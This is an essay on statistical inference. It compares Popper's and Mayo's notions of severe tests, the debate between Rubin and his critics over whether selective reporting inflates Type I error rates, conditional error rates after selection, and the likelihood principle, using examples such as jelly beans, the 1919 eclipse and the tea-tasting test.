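Suppose a hypothesis gives a result a probability of 0.9, while scientists relying on background knowledge would have given it only 0.1. The severity of the test is 0.9/0.1 = 9. If they would have given it 0.6, the severity is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The first test is six times as severe as the second, although the hypothesis gives the result the same probability in both.

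Popper sometimes subtracts one probability from the other instead of dividing them, and counts support as significant only if the difference is more than 1/2. On this rule the first result gives significant support, because 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the second does not, because 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. He uses the same difference to define a degree of corroboration, which is −1 if the evidence refutes the theory and never more than 1. He doubts that such numbers are useful in practice.

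No term in Popper's ratio depends on how anyone chose the hypothesis or the evidence. Suppose a test of green jelly beans has a 0.8 probability of a significant result if they cause acne and a 0.05 probability if they do not. If background knowledge makes it very unlikely that they do, p(e, b) is close to 0.05. The severity is then about 0.8/0.05 = 16, whether the tester planned the test in advance or found the result by searching.

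Disclosing the other 19 results would not change this. If each colour has its own participants and only green is in question, each of the other tests has a 0.95 probability of a nonsignificant result whether or not green causes acne. Including those results multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the severity is still 16. It falls only if we describe the evidence vaguely, as "at least one colour was significant". That has a probability of about 0.92 if green causes acne and 0.64 if no colour does, so the severity is only 1.4. Someone who has the full results has no obvious reason to discard most of the information.

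But if purple had been significant instead, the searcher would have written a paper about purple, and its severity would also have been 16. If no colour has any effect, this procedure still has a 64% chance of producing a hypothesis that scores 16. Popper's ratio measures how much better a hypothesis accounts for the evidence than background knowledge does, but not how easily a researcher could have found some hypothesis that did as well.

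Popper wrote that the formulas express corroboration only if the evidence e describes the results of genuine tests, and that this leaves an "intuitive element" in the definition. In one version, he requires e to describe the results of *all* attempts to refute the hypothesis. This would rule out the evidence of someone who tests green jelly beans five times and reports only the fifth test. It is less clear that it rules out the searcher's evidence, because the searcher tested green once and reported the result, and the other 19 tests were attempts to refute hypotheses about other colours.

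### Mayo's definition

Mayo uses Popper's word "severity" but defines it differently. She thinks Popper wanted tests that would probably have exposed a false theory, but could never say that any particular test would have done so, because that would mean calling the test reliable, and he thought claims of reliability relied on induction. Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, argues that Popper's followers made little progress because they could not show why anyone should accept that only severe tests provide evidence. Popper once wrote to her that he regretted not having studied statistics.

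On Mayo's definition, a claim passes a severe test if it fits the data and the test procedure would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, a review of the 1996 book in which Mayo developed this idea, gives a formula for it:

$$P\big(d(T(\sim\!H),H)>d(e,H)\big)$$

H is the claim, e is the observed data, and d is the distance between the data and what the claim leads us to expect. T(~H) is the data the procedure would produce if H were false. The formula gives the probability that those data would be further from the claim than the observed data are.

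Suppose the claim is that the student who tasted five cups of tea can do better than guess, and she gets all five right. A guesser would do worse than this with probability 31/32, so the claim passes with a severity of about 0.97. If she had got four right, a guesser would do worse with probability 26/32, and the severity would be about 0.81. Unlike severity, power depends on the testing rule and not on how many cups she actually got right.

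In this example, severity is 1 minus the p-value, and Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, says that this holds for significance tests in general if researchers design them properly. It doesn't hold if researchers search for the result. Suppose the experimenters invite 20 students and tell everyone about the best one, who got all five cups right. If all 20 were guessing, the probability that at least one would do this is

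$$1-\left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{20}\approx 0.47$$

The severity is therefore only about 0.53, although the best student did exactly as well as the student who was tested alone.

Similarly, the planner's claim about green jelly beans passes with a severity of 0.991, because the p-value was 0.009. The searcher had about a 16.5% chance of finding a p-value that small even if no colour has any effect, so the searcher's claim passes with a severity of only about 0.83. Mayo counts the search as part of the evidence, even though the measurements are the same, because the searcher would have looked for another colour if green had shown nothing, whereas the planner would have had nothing to report.

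Mayo calls this kind of damage a biasing selection effect. It occurs when the way people choose or generate data, hypotheses or a test's criterion makes the test much less severe, or its severity impossible to assess. The searcher's 20 comparisons made the test less severe, and readers couldn't work out by how much because the paper left out 19 of them.

Researchers can introduce biasing selection effects without bad intentions. In the 2018 text, Mayo discusses the committee that investigated Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist who had invented data. Its members were startled when researchers defended breaches of scientific method by saying that they had learned them in practice and that everyone around them did the same. The committee's examples include repeating an experiment until it works and leaving out participants with unwelcome results. The people who did these things may have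 been sincere, but they would probably have found support for their hypotheses even if the hypotheses were false.

One might object that Mayo is judging the searcher by things that did not happen. Green was significant and purple was not, so it should not matter what the searcher would have done if purple had been significant. Mayo replies that her main complaint is that the searcher has done a poor job of telling a real effect from a chance one in this case, not that the method often goes wrong in the long run. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody makes toast has a bad long-run record, but it is also a poor guide to whether the kitchen is on fire tonight.

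### When it is safe to use data twice

Worrall and Giere argued that data used to construct a hypothesis cannot also test it, since the hypothesis will fit them no matter what. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, disagrees, and she does not think researchers need to test every hypothesis on new data.

Mayo points out that saying a hypothesis will pass "no matter what" can mean two things. It can mean that the hypothesis will pass whatever the data turn out to be, which is true of any hypothesis built to fit them. It can also mean that the hypothesis will pass whether it is true or false, which does not follow from the first. She imagines a test that rings a bell whenever a hypothesis passes. If researchers always build their hypotheses to fit the data, the bell will ring every time. But the test's severity depends on how often the bell rings for a false hypothesis, and in some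 cases it never does.

For example, Mayo calculates from the SAT scores of the students in her logic class that their average is 1121. She used the scores to arrive at the hypothesis, but nobody would ask her to test it on other students. Opinion polls are less certain but work similarly. If 45% of a random sample approve of the president, the pollster may estimate that between 42% and 48% of the population do. The estimate was bound to fit the sample, but estimates made this way are right about 95% of the time. A pollster who always announces that at least half the population approves, whatever the sample shows, does not build his hypothesis from the data, but his method is much worse.

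#### The dented Camaro

Mayo says that a dent in her 1976 Camaro first convinced her that data used to construct a hypothesis can also be a good test of it. Finding out what had hit the car meant looking for a tail fin that matched the dent, so the dent both suggested the hypothesis about the type of car and was the evidence for it. Mayo thinks the evidence was excellent, because the dent could hardly have had that shape unless that type of fin had made it. With a shapeless scrape, the same search would have found dozens of cars that fitted equally well, and picking one would have been no better than guessing.

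#### The blurred eclipse plates

Mayo's most controversial example is the 1919 eclipse, which Popper had used as a model of a risky test. Einstein's theory implied that starlight passing the edge of the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), and Newton's implied 0.87. Astronomers photographed the stars around the eclipsed sun from Sobral in Brazil and from the island of Príncipe, off West Africa, and compared these photographs with others of the same stars taken at night.

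One telescope at Sobral gave a bending of 1.98, with a standard error (the typical random error in the estimate) of 0.18. The telescope on Príncipe gave 1.61, with a standard error of 0.45. The Sobral figure is more than six standard errors above Newton's value, so Mayo puts the severity of the test against Newton at nearly 1. The Príncipe figure is about 1.6 standard errors above it, which gives a severity of around 0.95.

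However, another telescope at Sobral gave a result close to Newton's value. The astronomers discarded it, saying that the sun's heat had distorted the telescope's mirror and spoiled the focus. This explanation looks like the sort of excuse Popper warned against. Nobody had proposed it in advance, the blurred plates were both its source and the evidence for it, and it protected Einstein's theory from an unwelcome result. John Earman and Clark Glymour later criticised the astronomer Arthur Eddington for suppressing the Sobral result, and saw no decisive reason to throw out those measurements and keep the ones from Príncipe.

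Mayo answers that the astronomers had good grounds for the excuse. The stars looked quite different on the discarded plates than on the comparison plates from July, when the telescope was back in focus. The plates from the other Sobral telescope showed no such difference. For the stars the astronomers could observe, Einstein's theory predicted a shift of only about 0.015 mm on the plate, and a small change of focus could produce an error just as large. Andrew Crommelin, one of the scientists who discussed the discarded plates, calculated that they would give 1.54 if the bad focus had not altered their scale, which is closer to Einstein's value than to Newton's.

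The timing also counts in the astronomers' favour. At three in the morning after the eclipse, they wrote in their notes that the focus was bad and that they doubted the plates would be of much use. They could not yet have known which theory the plates would support, because they did not have the comparison plates until July. But nobody can check whether they would have discarded equally blurred plates that supported Einstein. If they would have kept them, the procedure was biased, even though the focus really was bad. Mayo's best evidence against this suspicion is that Newton's many defenders had a strong motive to object to the decision but could not find good grounds to do so.

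Newton's defenders also made excuses. Before the eclipse, the physicist Oliver Lodge promised that if the results favoured Einstein, he would save Newton's theory by changing the properties of the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. They did, and he kept his promise. Another physicist, Frederick Lindemann, pointed out that this approach needed a different value of the same constant for each effect it was meant to explain. With that much freedom, Lodge could have saved Newton's theory whether or not it was true, so announcing his plan in advance did not make it a good one.

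#### The DNA database

In her 2026 post, Mayo considers searching a database for someone whose DNA matches a sample from a crime. She thinks a match is strong evidence, even though the police did not suspect this person before the search, if false matches and missed matches are both extremely rare.

Suppose the database contains a million profiles, and the chance that an innocent person's profile matches is one in a billion. The expected number of false matches is

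$$1{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}=0.001$$

Twenty tests of harmless jelly beans at the 0.05 level will produce, on average, 20 × 0.05 = 1 false positive. The police made 50,000 times as many comparisons as the searcher but should expect only a thousandth as many false positives.

The calculation depends on the one-in-a-billion figure being correct. If mixed-up or contaminated samples raise the chance of a false match to one in a million, the police should expect one false match too. A long search is therefore not always worse than a short one, but anyone who relies on a long search has to know the error rate of each comparison very accurately.

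In the cases of the Camaro, the eclipse plates and the DNA search, people also knew beforehand that there was something to explain. Something had dented the car, something had blurred the plates, and somebody had left the DNA. Ruling out other cars or other suspects therefore makes the remaining one more likely. The jelly bean searcher did not know that any colour causes acne, so ruling out 19 colours does little to make it more likely that green does.

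### What the researcher hopes for

As Rubin notes, Mayo agrees with Popper that it doesn't matter if a researcher's hopes influence the choice of test. Suppose a man decides to test whether a sweet manufacturer's green jelly beans cause acne because he hopes to embarrass the company. He fixes the number of participants, the way of scoring acne and a significance level of 0.05, then runs the test once. If the jelly beans are harmless, he has a 5% chance of a significant result, the same as the manufacturer's own scientist would have.

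His grudge might also lead him to choose a bad test, such as one in which the person scoring the acne knows who ate the jelly beans. But other people can see this fault in the description of the test and object to it without knowing why he chose that test.

Mayo treats searching through results differently because the choice of what to report then depends on how the results came out. If the man tests 20 colours and reports whichever is significant, 5% is no longer his chance of a false positive. She objects to this procedure, not to his grudge. Discussing Fresnel's work on light, she writes that "Psyches have nothing to do with it". She wants to know how reliable a test was, and thinks adequate scientific reports are enough to find out.

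Rubin doubts that Mayo can so easily leave researchers' motives out of judging whether a test is severe. He takes an example from her work with the statistician David Cox, in which a researcher plans to fit a straight line relating two quantities but ends up relating their logarithms instead. Mayo and Cox say she must correct for the selection if she ran both analyses and chose the logarithms because they gave the more significant result, but not if she chose them because their relation was closer to the straight line the method assumes.

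But the logarithms might give both the more significant result and the straighter line. Two researchers could then have the same data, run the same analyses and publish the same paper, and Mayo would have to ask them both why they preferred the logarithms. Critics complain that this makes the strength of evidence depend on intentions "locked up in the scientist's head".

The best defence of Mayo is that the researcher's reason for choosing an analysis matters only as evidence of what the researcher would have done with different data. If one analysis had given the straighter line and another the more significant result, one researcher would have chosen the first and the other the second, so their procedures differ, as two computer programs might. Anyone can check a program by running it on other data, but the only record of a researcher's procedure may be her own memory, and if she was pleased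 with both features of the result, she may not know which one determined her choice.

Readers can sometimes assess a test's severity without knowing the researcher's intentions. If her paper reports both analyses, they can assume the worst, that she would have relied on whichever was significant, and correct for two tests. If she never mentions the other analysis, they can't work out Mayo's severity at all. Popper's measure depends only on what she has made public, and Rubin argues that the relevant error rate depends only on the inference she reports. Both are therefore much easier to apply, but a reader who has only the two papers on green jelly beans will give the researcher who searched for a result the same 16 as the one who planned her test.

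## Does selective reporting change the error rate of the test that is reported?

Rubin thinks selective reporting does not change the test's error rate. He calls his position the formal inference approach because he thinks the inference a researcher formally reports determines the relevant Type I error rate. The searcher reported one comparison, so Rubin gives it the usual rate of 0.05. Error statisticians such as Mayo also count the 19 comparisons the searcher left out, which raises the rate to as much as 0.642.

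The two figures differ because Mayo and Rubin imagine repeating the study in different ways. A Type I error rate describes a long run of repeated studies that nobody carries out, so someone has to decide what counts as a repetition. Mayo includes everything the searcher did, which was to test 20 colours and write up whatever was significant, while Rubin includes only what the paper describes. Rubin cites Fisher, who wrote that the populations in a significance test "have no objective reality" and come from the statistician's imagination.

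Rubin traces the disagreement to the distinction between discovery and justification. Error statisticians put the selection of hypotheses and data in the context of justification because they regard it as part of the test. Rubin puts it in the context of discovery. He quotes Popper's remark that how people come by their theories is irrelevant to validity, and adds "or statistical hypotheses" in square brackets after "theories". The addition matters because other people can test a theory about jelly beans on new data after the study that suggested it, whereas a statistical hypothesis is about a single study. The searcher chose the reported hypothesis by looking at that study's results.

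### Three kinds of inference

Rubin says the error rate that goes with a paper depends on the kind of claim the paper makes. In an *individual* inference, the researcher uses one test to decide about one hypothesis, such as "People who eat green jelly beans have more acne." Only the test of green jelly beans can lead to a false rejection here, so the error rate is 0.05. Rubin says it stays at 0.05 even if the researcher makes a separate decision about each of 19 other colours.

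A *union-intersection* inference is a claim that at least one of several things is true, such as "at least one of the 20 colours causes acne". The claim is a union ("red or blue or green" and so on), and its null hypothesis is an intersection (no effect for red, and none for blue, and none for green, and so on). A significant result for any one colour is enough to reject that null hypothesis, so the error rate is the familywise rate. For independent tests, this is 0.642 unless the researcher corrects it by testing each colour at 0.0025.

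An *intersection-union* inference is a claim that all of several things are true, such as "every colour causes acne". The researcher makes the claim only if all 20 tests are significant, which keeps the error rate at or below 0.05 without any correction. In the worst case, 19 colours have enormous effects and one has none. The 19 tests are then practically certain to be significant, so the researcher makes the false claim whenever the remaining test is also significant, which happens 5% of the time. But the procedure has low power. If every colour causes acne and each independent test has an 80% chance of detecting it, all 20 will be significant only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012).

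Rubin (2023), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, agrees that a correction is necessary in one example. A researcher reports that women had more left-wing attitudes than men, citing tests on abortion (p = 0.011), environmentalism (p = 0.979) and the death penalty (p = 0.150). Since only one of these is significant, the researcher must have been willing to accept a significant result on any one of them as enough. This makes it a union-intersection inference, with an error rate of 1 − 0.95³, or 0.143. But readers can see all three tests, so they can make the correction themselves by dividing 0.05 by 3. The abortion result is still significant, because 0.011 is below the corrected threshold of 0.017.

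Rubin accepts corrections for the tests a reported claim depends on and rejects them for other tests. He thinks claims usually rest on a single test. He cites a review of 109 articles from two psychology journals, in which Miguel García-Pérez found that every case of multiple testing consisted of single tests of individual hypotheses. In *Redundant Multiple Testing Corrections*, Rubin (2024) complains that researchers sometimes correct for a joint claim but never make one, and discuss each hypothesis separately.

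### The missing outlier

In the 2026 paper's main example, a researcher tests for a difference in self-esteem between men and women. With all participants included, the test gives t(326) = 1.88, p = 0.061. (t is the difference between the group means in standard errors, and the number in brackets is two less than the number of participants.) Without one outlier, it gives t(325) = 2.16, p = 0.032, and the researcher reports only this result.

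Error statisticians count both tests, because the researcher would have reported the first if it had been significant, so they put the error rate at up to 0.098. Rubin puts it at exactly 0.05. He argues that the two tests share a substantive hypothesis but have different statistical hypotheses, one about samples with outliers and the other about samples without them. The researcher made a claim only about samples without outliers. In a long run of studies in which the researcher always removes outliers and tests once, 5% will produce a false rejection.

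Rubin says that anyone who applies the 0.098 to this one hypothesis commits a fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole is true of its parts. The probability that at least one of the two tests is significant is 0.098, but neither test has that probability of being significant on its own. Rubin compares talk of inflated error rates to saying that somebody's height has increased because a friend is taller.

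Rubin is right to correct anyone who says that the reported test had a 9.8% chance of a false positive. But Mayo's 0.098 is the error rate of the whole procedure that produced the paper, and in a passage that Rubin quotes, she doubts that such a "hunting expedition" has done a good job of avoiding a mistake.

Rubin replies with an example of 20 athletes who take a drug test. If an official searches the results for a positive one and announces it, the search does not make the test any less accurate for the athlete who failed it. Rubin is right about this, but if all 20 athletes are clean and the test gives a false positive for 5% of clean athletes, the official will find at least one positive result to announce 64% of the time.

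In another of Rubin's examples, a researcher tests a joint hypothesis with 20 parts, correctly sets the threshold at 0.0025, and finds that the smallest p-value is 0.004. The researcher then drops ten of the parts, keeps the one with 0.004, and writes a paper about the remaining ten, for which the corrected threshold is 0.005. The researcher knew before starting the second analysis that it would succeed. Rubin says that even here the error rate is still 0.05, which is true in a long run of studies that always test those ten parts. But if there are no effects and the tests are independent, a researcher who is prepared to do this will reject 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, of the time. A researcher who is prepared to keep dropping parts until only the best is left will reject 64% of the time, just like the searcher.

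A better argument against the error statistician's figure is that often nobody can calculate it. The researcher who removed the outlier succeeded at the second attempt, but with a different sample might have gone on to switch outcome measures or recruit more participants, and could have run any number of tests. Rubin points out that even full disclosure doesn't solve this, because readers learn only how many tests the researcher ran on this sample, not how many there would have been on others. This is a real difficulty for anyone who wants an exact error rate, but it is no reason to think that the rate is 0.05.

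### Goeman's objection

Jelle Goeman, a statistician at Leiden University Medical Center, thinks Rubin has misunderstood what the familywise error rate is for. He made this objection in a 2022 review of Rubin's earlier paper, *When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing*. Goeman says a proper correction limits the probability that a study makes any false claim, whichever hypotheses are true. Textbooks usually explain the rate by supposing that no colour of jelly bean causes acne, which makes corrections look relevant only to people interested in that joint hypothesis, but he says this is just the worst case.

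Suppose purple and teal jelly beans cause acne and the other 18 colours do not. A study that reports effects for teal and mauve has missed the effect of purple and produced a false positive for mauve. With independent tests at the 5% level and no correction, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 0.60. The joint hypothesis that no colour causes acne is false here, so rejecting it cannot be a Type I error, but a correction would still reduce the risk of false positives for individual colours such as mauve.

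Goeman also finds Rubin's advice illogical. In a summary on his *multiple testing* web page, Rubin says that a researcher can claim a link between green jelly beans and acne without a correction, but needs a correction to claim that "jelly beans of one or more colours cause acne". If green jelly beans cause acne, then at least one colour does, so Rubin seems to allow the more precise claim without a correction but forbid the vaguer one that follows from it.

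Rubin answers that Goeman confuses the parts of a joint hypothesis with separate hypotheses. When researchers test a joint hypothesis, he says, they treat its parts as interchangeable, and a significant result shows only that the null hypothesis is false for at least one of them. He compares this to an analysis of variance, which can show that group means are not all equal without showing which ones differ. Anyone who then draws a conclusion about green alone commits the fallacy of division again.

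This is true of an analysis of variance but not of the correction for 20 colours. If a researcher tests each colour at 0.0025 and green passes, the probability that a harmless colour would pass was 0.0025. This is surely low enough for a claim about green, even by Rubin's standards.

Rubin could give a better reply to the charge of illogicality. Someone who tests only green jelly beans and infers that at least one colour causes acne has an error rate of 0.05. The rate is 0.642 only for someone who would have accepted a significant result for any of the 20 colours. But what a researcher would have accepted is a fact about the search, which Rubin's approach is supposed to ignore. If he goes only by what the paper reports, researchers can get a lower error rate by hiding their other tests. Rubin says in a note that the searcher could even leave out the colour, and write only that people who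 ate jelly beans had more acne, without affecting the 0.05. A colleague who reported all 20 tests and concluded that at least one colour causes acne would have a rate of 0.642.

Greenland (2022), an epidemiologist reviewing the same paper, agreed with Rubin and said that many specialists in epidemiologic methods had long held this view. His reservation was that Rubin considered only a conventional correction or none, when researchers could use multilevel models, which estimate all the effects together and pull extreme estimates towards the rest.

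Even Goeman allows that uncorrected tests might be defensible if a study presented all 20 results side by side with equal emphasis. He objects that the researchers in the comic pick out one significant result and publish it without the others. His objection is about which results reach the reader, and neither side's main error rate, 0.05 or 0.642, measures that directly.

### Jelly beans and bullet holes

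Rubin concedes that hiding 19 null results may bias the searcher's substantive claim that eating jelly beans causes acne, even though it doesn't change the error rate of the statistical test. Whether the claim is biased depends on what null results show. If they are evidence that the other colours are harmless, the searcher has hidden 19 results against the claim and reported the only one in its favour. If they are merely an absence of evidence, Rubin says that readers can ignore them. Hiding a result showing that red jelly beans *reduce* acne would be worse. Hiding a null result for M&Ms wouldn't matter in either case, because the claim is about jelly beans.

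Power decides between these readings. Suppose every colour causes acne and each test has 80% power. The probability that exactly one of 20 independent tests is significant is

$$20\times 0.8\times 0.2^{19}\approx 8\times 10^{-13}$$

so the null results would practically refute the claim that jelly beans in general cause acne. With 10% power, the probability is 0.27, which is not very different from the 0.38 we would get if no colour had any effect. Rubin is then right that the null results show little. But the significant result doesn't show much either, because a test with 10% power is only twice as likely to be significant when there is an effect as when there isn't. If the tests were too weak for the other 19 results to count, it is hard to see why the one for green should.

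Rubin relies mainly on criticism to find hidden null results. Readers can ask why anybody would test only green jelly beans and whether the researcher tried other colours, and they may well do so because green is an odd choice. But many searches end in a hypothesis that looks natural, and Rubin's note about leaving out the colour shows how easily a researcher can avoid the question.

Mayo's favourite illustration of the problem with such searches is the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn, paints a target around a cluster of bullet holes, and shows it to a friend as proof of his skill. Suppose the target covers a hundredth of the wall and contains five holes. The probability that five random shots would all hit a target of that size, in that place, is one in ten billion. Rubin says that this calculation remains valid for a hypothetical marksman who fires at a target that is already there,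 and that the fraud invalidates only the substantive claim that the man is a good shot. But the friend wanted to know only whether the man can shoot, and the calculation does not help to answer that question.

Rubin classes the sharpshooter's fraud with systematic errors, such as faulty measurements, which Type I error rates are not meant to cover. This does not seem quite right, because the cluster may be due to pure chance, and the sharpshooter selects the most impressive cluster by painting the target around it. Similarly, if green jelly beans are harmless, the searcher's result may be due entirely to random sampling error, which Type I error rates are meant to cover.

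The same problem arises with an experiment by the psychologist Joseph Simmons and colleagues. By trying several analyses, they got a significant result (p = 0.040) suggesting that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people younger. The analysis adjusted for participants' fathers' ages, and without that adjustment p was 0.33. Rubin suggests that the finding may be a real difference with a wrong interpretation, which would make the error theoretical rather than statistical. But a song can't change anybody's date of birth, so if the researchers assigned the songs at random, any difference in age between the groups must be due to chance.

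### The error rate among reported results

Rubin's 0.05 includes all the studies in which green was not significant and the result went unreported, and each of these counts as an error avoided. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, propose a different rate, the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis given that somebody selected it for testing. This is one form of the conditional error rate.

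In an example from Fithian and colleagues, scientists measure many quantities, each with a standard error of 1, and test only those whose estimates are more than 1 away from zero. They use the usual 5% test, which rejects the null hypothesis when the estimate is more than 1.96 away from zero. A quantity whose true value is zero has a 5% chance of being rejected this way, but only a 32% chance of being tested. The error rate among the true null hypotheses that scientists test is therefore 0.05/0.32, or about 0.16. Fithian and colleagues say scientists should control this rate rather than the 5% rate, because "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked".

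Gross, Taylor and Tibshirani (2015), in *A Selective Approach to Internal Inference*, make the same point with a coin. Somebody flips it nine times, gets eight heads, and decides to test whether it favours heads. A fair coin gives eight or more heads with probability 10/512, or about 0.02. But if there had been eight tails, the same person would have tested for a bias towards tails. A fair coin gives more heads than tails half the time, so the probability of at least eight heads, given that this person is testing for heads, is about 0.04, which is also the p-value of an ordinary two-sided test. (The paper gives figures about half as large, apparently by mistake.) People who insist on a two-sided test here are already correcting for the fact that the data suggested the hypothesis.

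Selection for publication works in the same way. If green jelly beans are harmless, the p-value of a well-behaved test is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the researcher reports the result only if p is at most 0.05. The p-values that readers see are then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.05, and the probability of one as small as the searcher's is

$$P(p\leq 0.009\mid p\leq 0.05)=\frac{0.009}{0.05}=0.18$$

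So a reported p-value of 0.009 is not very surprising, even if green jelly beans do nothing. The usual rule of rejecting at 0.05 does even worse. Sood (2024) points out in *Selective inference is easier with p-values* that readers who see only significant results can face a Type I error rate of 1, because every harmless colour they read about is a false positive.

Dividing a p-value by 0.05 assumes that every significant result has the same chance of reaching readers, whether its p-value is 0.04 or 0.001 (Hung and Fithian 2019, *Statistical Methods for Replicability Assessment*). The assumption holds if the searcher would have reported green at any p-value up to 0.05. If the searcher would have reported only the best of several significant colours, small p-values would be more common among the reported ones. With 20 harmless colours and independent tests, green's adjusted p-value would then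 rise from 0.18 to 0.165/0.642, or about 0.26.

Other kinds of p-hacking move the figure in the opposite direction. People who adjust an analysis little by little tend to stop just below 0.05, so if there is no effect, their p-values cluster near the threshold and very small ones are rarer. Sood concludes that dividing by 0.05 should be safe for p-hacked results too. That is reasonable for someone who removes outliers one at a time, but not for someone who picks the smallest of 20 independent p-values.

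The charge of division does not apply to the 0.18, because it is a probability about green jelly beans alone, and the other 19 colours do not enter the calculation. The planner would also get 0.18 if they had tested only green but would have left a nonsignificant result unreported. This conditional error rate therefore measures something different from the familywise rate, which depends on how many colours the researcher tried.

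Another of Rubin's usual objections also fails against the 0.18. He often accuses people who worry about inflated error rates of confusing the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis with the probability that a rejected null hypothesis is true. The 0.18 does not involve this confusion, because it assumes that green jelly beans are harmless, as any Type I error rate must, and requires no prior probability.

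### What use is a hypothetical error rate?

Rubin could reply that the searcher's inference does not condition on the result being reported. In his 2023 paper, he says that researchers who pick out a promising result usually make an "unconditional" inference about the data they selected. He gives the example of a person who keeps throwing a 20-sided die until it lands on 8, which happens on the 20th throw. The person reports only that throw and says, correctly, that the probability of getting an 8 on it was 0.05.

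Suppose a friend wants to know whether a twenty-sided die is loaded, but she hears only about throws that come up 8. She will hear about an 8 from a fair die as well as from a loaded one. The probability that a fair die comes up 8 on a given throw is still 0.05, but the report of an 8 gives her no reason to suspect the die.

Rubin defends such statements by distinguishing valid arguments from sound ones. The argument that Tibbles is grey because all cats are grey and Tibbles is a cat is valid, even though many cats aren't grey. In the same way, he says, an error rate describes what would happen if all of a test's assumptions were true, and the statement holds whether or not anyone checks them. Greenland and his colleagues include among a p-value's assumptions that nobody selected the result because of its size. Rubin can agree that this is false of the searcher's result and still call the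 0.05 valid. But then a reader can't learn the actual error rate from it, just as nobody can learn what colour Tibbles is from the argument about cats.

Rubin's hypothetical rate is useful to someone who plans to give green jelly beans to new participants. If the new study tests only green, and people will hear the result whether or not it is significant, its chance of a false positive is 0.05, whatever the searcher did. The rate is a poor guide to the searcher's own test of green, because readers would not have heard about that test if its result had not been significant.

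The conditional rate has a drawback, which Fithian and colleagues acknowledge: once we condition on selection, we can no longer use the selection itself as evidence, however surprising it was. Suppose everyone knew that the planner was testing green and would have noticed if no result appeared. Then the fact that p fell below 0.05 would be informative, and dividing by 0.05 would discard that information, so the right figure for that planner is 0.009. The figure of 0.18 is appropriate when readers can't see the failures, as is true for most readers of most journals.

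Hung and Fithian used the conditional rate to estimate how many results were false across many papers. They analysed the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, in which several hundred psychologists repeated 100 studies published in 2008. Of the original results, 91 were significant, but 64% of the repetitions failed to find a significant effect in the same direction. Hung and Fithian could use 68 of the significant originals. Among these, the p-values of any studies that found an effect where there was none should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, with about half above 0.025. Doubling the number of p-values above 0.025 therefore gives a cautious estimate of how many results were false. They estimated that about 32% of the studies had claimed an effect in the wrong direction or one too small to matter. Among studies with p-values below 0.005, the estimate was 7%.

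This analysis also bears on Rubin's account of why so many psychology results fail to replicate. Rubin argues that Type I error rates stay at their nominal level, so unrecognised systematic errors must cause the surprising number of failures. Hung and Fithian find that selecting significant results could explain most of the pattern without any such errors. Selection may not explain everything, since they also estimate that 35% of the true effects were smaller in the replications. But a Type I error rate that ignores selection cannot measure how much of the failure is due to selection.

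### A search without a searcher

Gross and colleagues simulated a search done by a computer. The program received an outcome and a large set of variables unrelated to it. It used the lasso, a standard method for choosing a few useful variables from many, to build a single predictor of the outcome. It then tested whether this predictor was related to the outcome, using an ordinary significance test at the 0.05 level. Across 2,000 runs on random data, the result was significant 99.9% of the time.

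The program had no motive to favor any result. It also ran only one significance test each time, so there was no family of tests to divide. Rubin would presumably say that the error rate is 0.05, because the reported inference is about one particular predictor. The test would be wrong only 5% of the time in a long run of studies that kept this predictor and drew new random outcomes, but the program builds a new predictor for each new set of outcomes.

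Popper's warning against psychologism does not help us choose between 0.05 and 0.999, because the example involves no psychology. The warning does not help with the jelly beans either, because software that tested the 20 colours and printed any significant result would have the same error rates as the human searcher.

Rubin can still appeal to the other half of Popper's remark, which excludes the history of a hypothesis as well as its psychology. The search is part of the history of the claim about green jelly beans. But for the lasso program, that history is code that anyone can read and run again. Disclosing the code would not settle the dispute, because Rubin holds that an individual inference keeps its nominal error rate even when the researcher reports the whole search. On his view, a paper could have an error rate of 5% even though the attached program that produced it is wrong 99.9%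 of the time when there is nothing to find.

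## Does a Bayesian need to know how a hypothesis was chosen?

Mayo and Rubin disagree about which error rate applies to the searcher's paper, but both think that some error rate does. Many Bayesians think that error rates stop mattering once the data are in. They accept the likelihood principle, which holds that data bear on hypotheses only through the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis. A familywise error rate also depends on data that nobody observed, such as the significant result the searcher could have found for purple jelly beans.

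Bayesians multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, a calculation that includes neither the date of a hypothesis nor the number of rejected alternatives. The philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz, whom Mayo quotes in her 2026 post on preregistration, concluded in 1977 that the likelihood principle implies "the irrelevance of predesignation", meaning that it makes no difference whether somebody thought of a hypothesis beforehand or introduced it to explain known effects. Rosenkrantz therefore agrees with Popper about the origins of hypotheses, but Popper would have rejected his reason because Popper denied that evidence can make a hypothesis probable.

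### When to stop collecting data

The usual test case for the principle is the decision about when to stop an experiment. Suppose the student tries twelve cups to test her claim that she can taste whether the milk went in first. She gets nine right and three wrong, including the last. One experimenter had planned to serve twelve cups, and another had planned to stop at her third mistake.

For the first experimenter, the p-value is the probability that a guesser gets at least nine of the twelve cups right, which is 299/4096, or 0.073. For the second, it is the probability that a guesser reaches the twelfth cup with no more than two mistakes, which is 67/2048, or 0.033. The student gave the same answers in both cases, but only the second experimenter's result is significant at the 5% level.

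The likelihood ratio is the same for both. If the student gets each cup right with probability θ, the probability of the result is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan, because nine right answers and three wrong ones can come in 220 orders. Under the second plan the last answer has to be wrong, which leaves 55 orders. When we compare a talented student (θ = 3/4) with a guesser (θ = 1/2), the 220 or the 55 cancels:

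$$\frac{(3/4)^9(1/4)^3}{(1/2)^{12}}\approx 4.8$$

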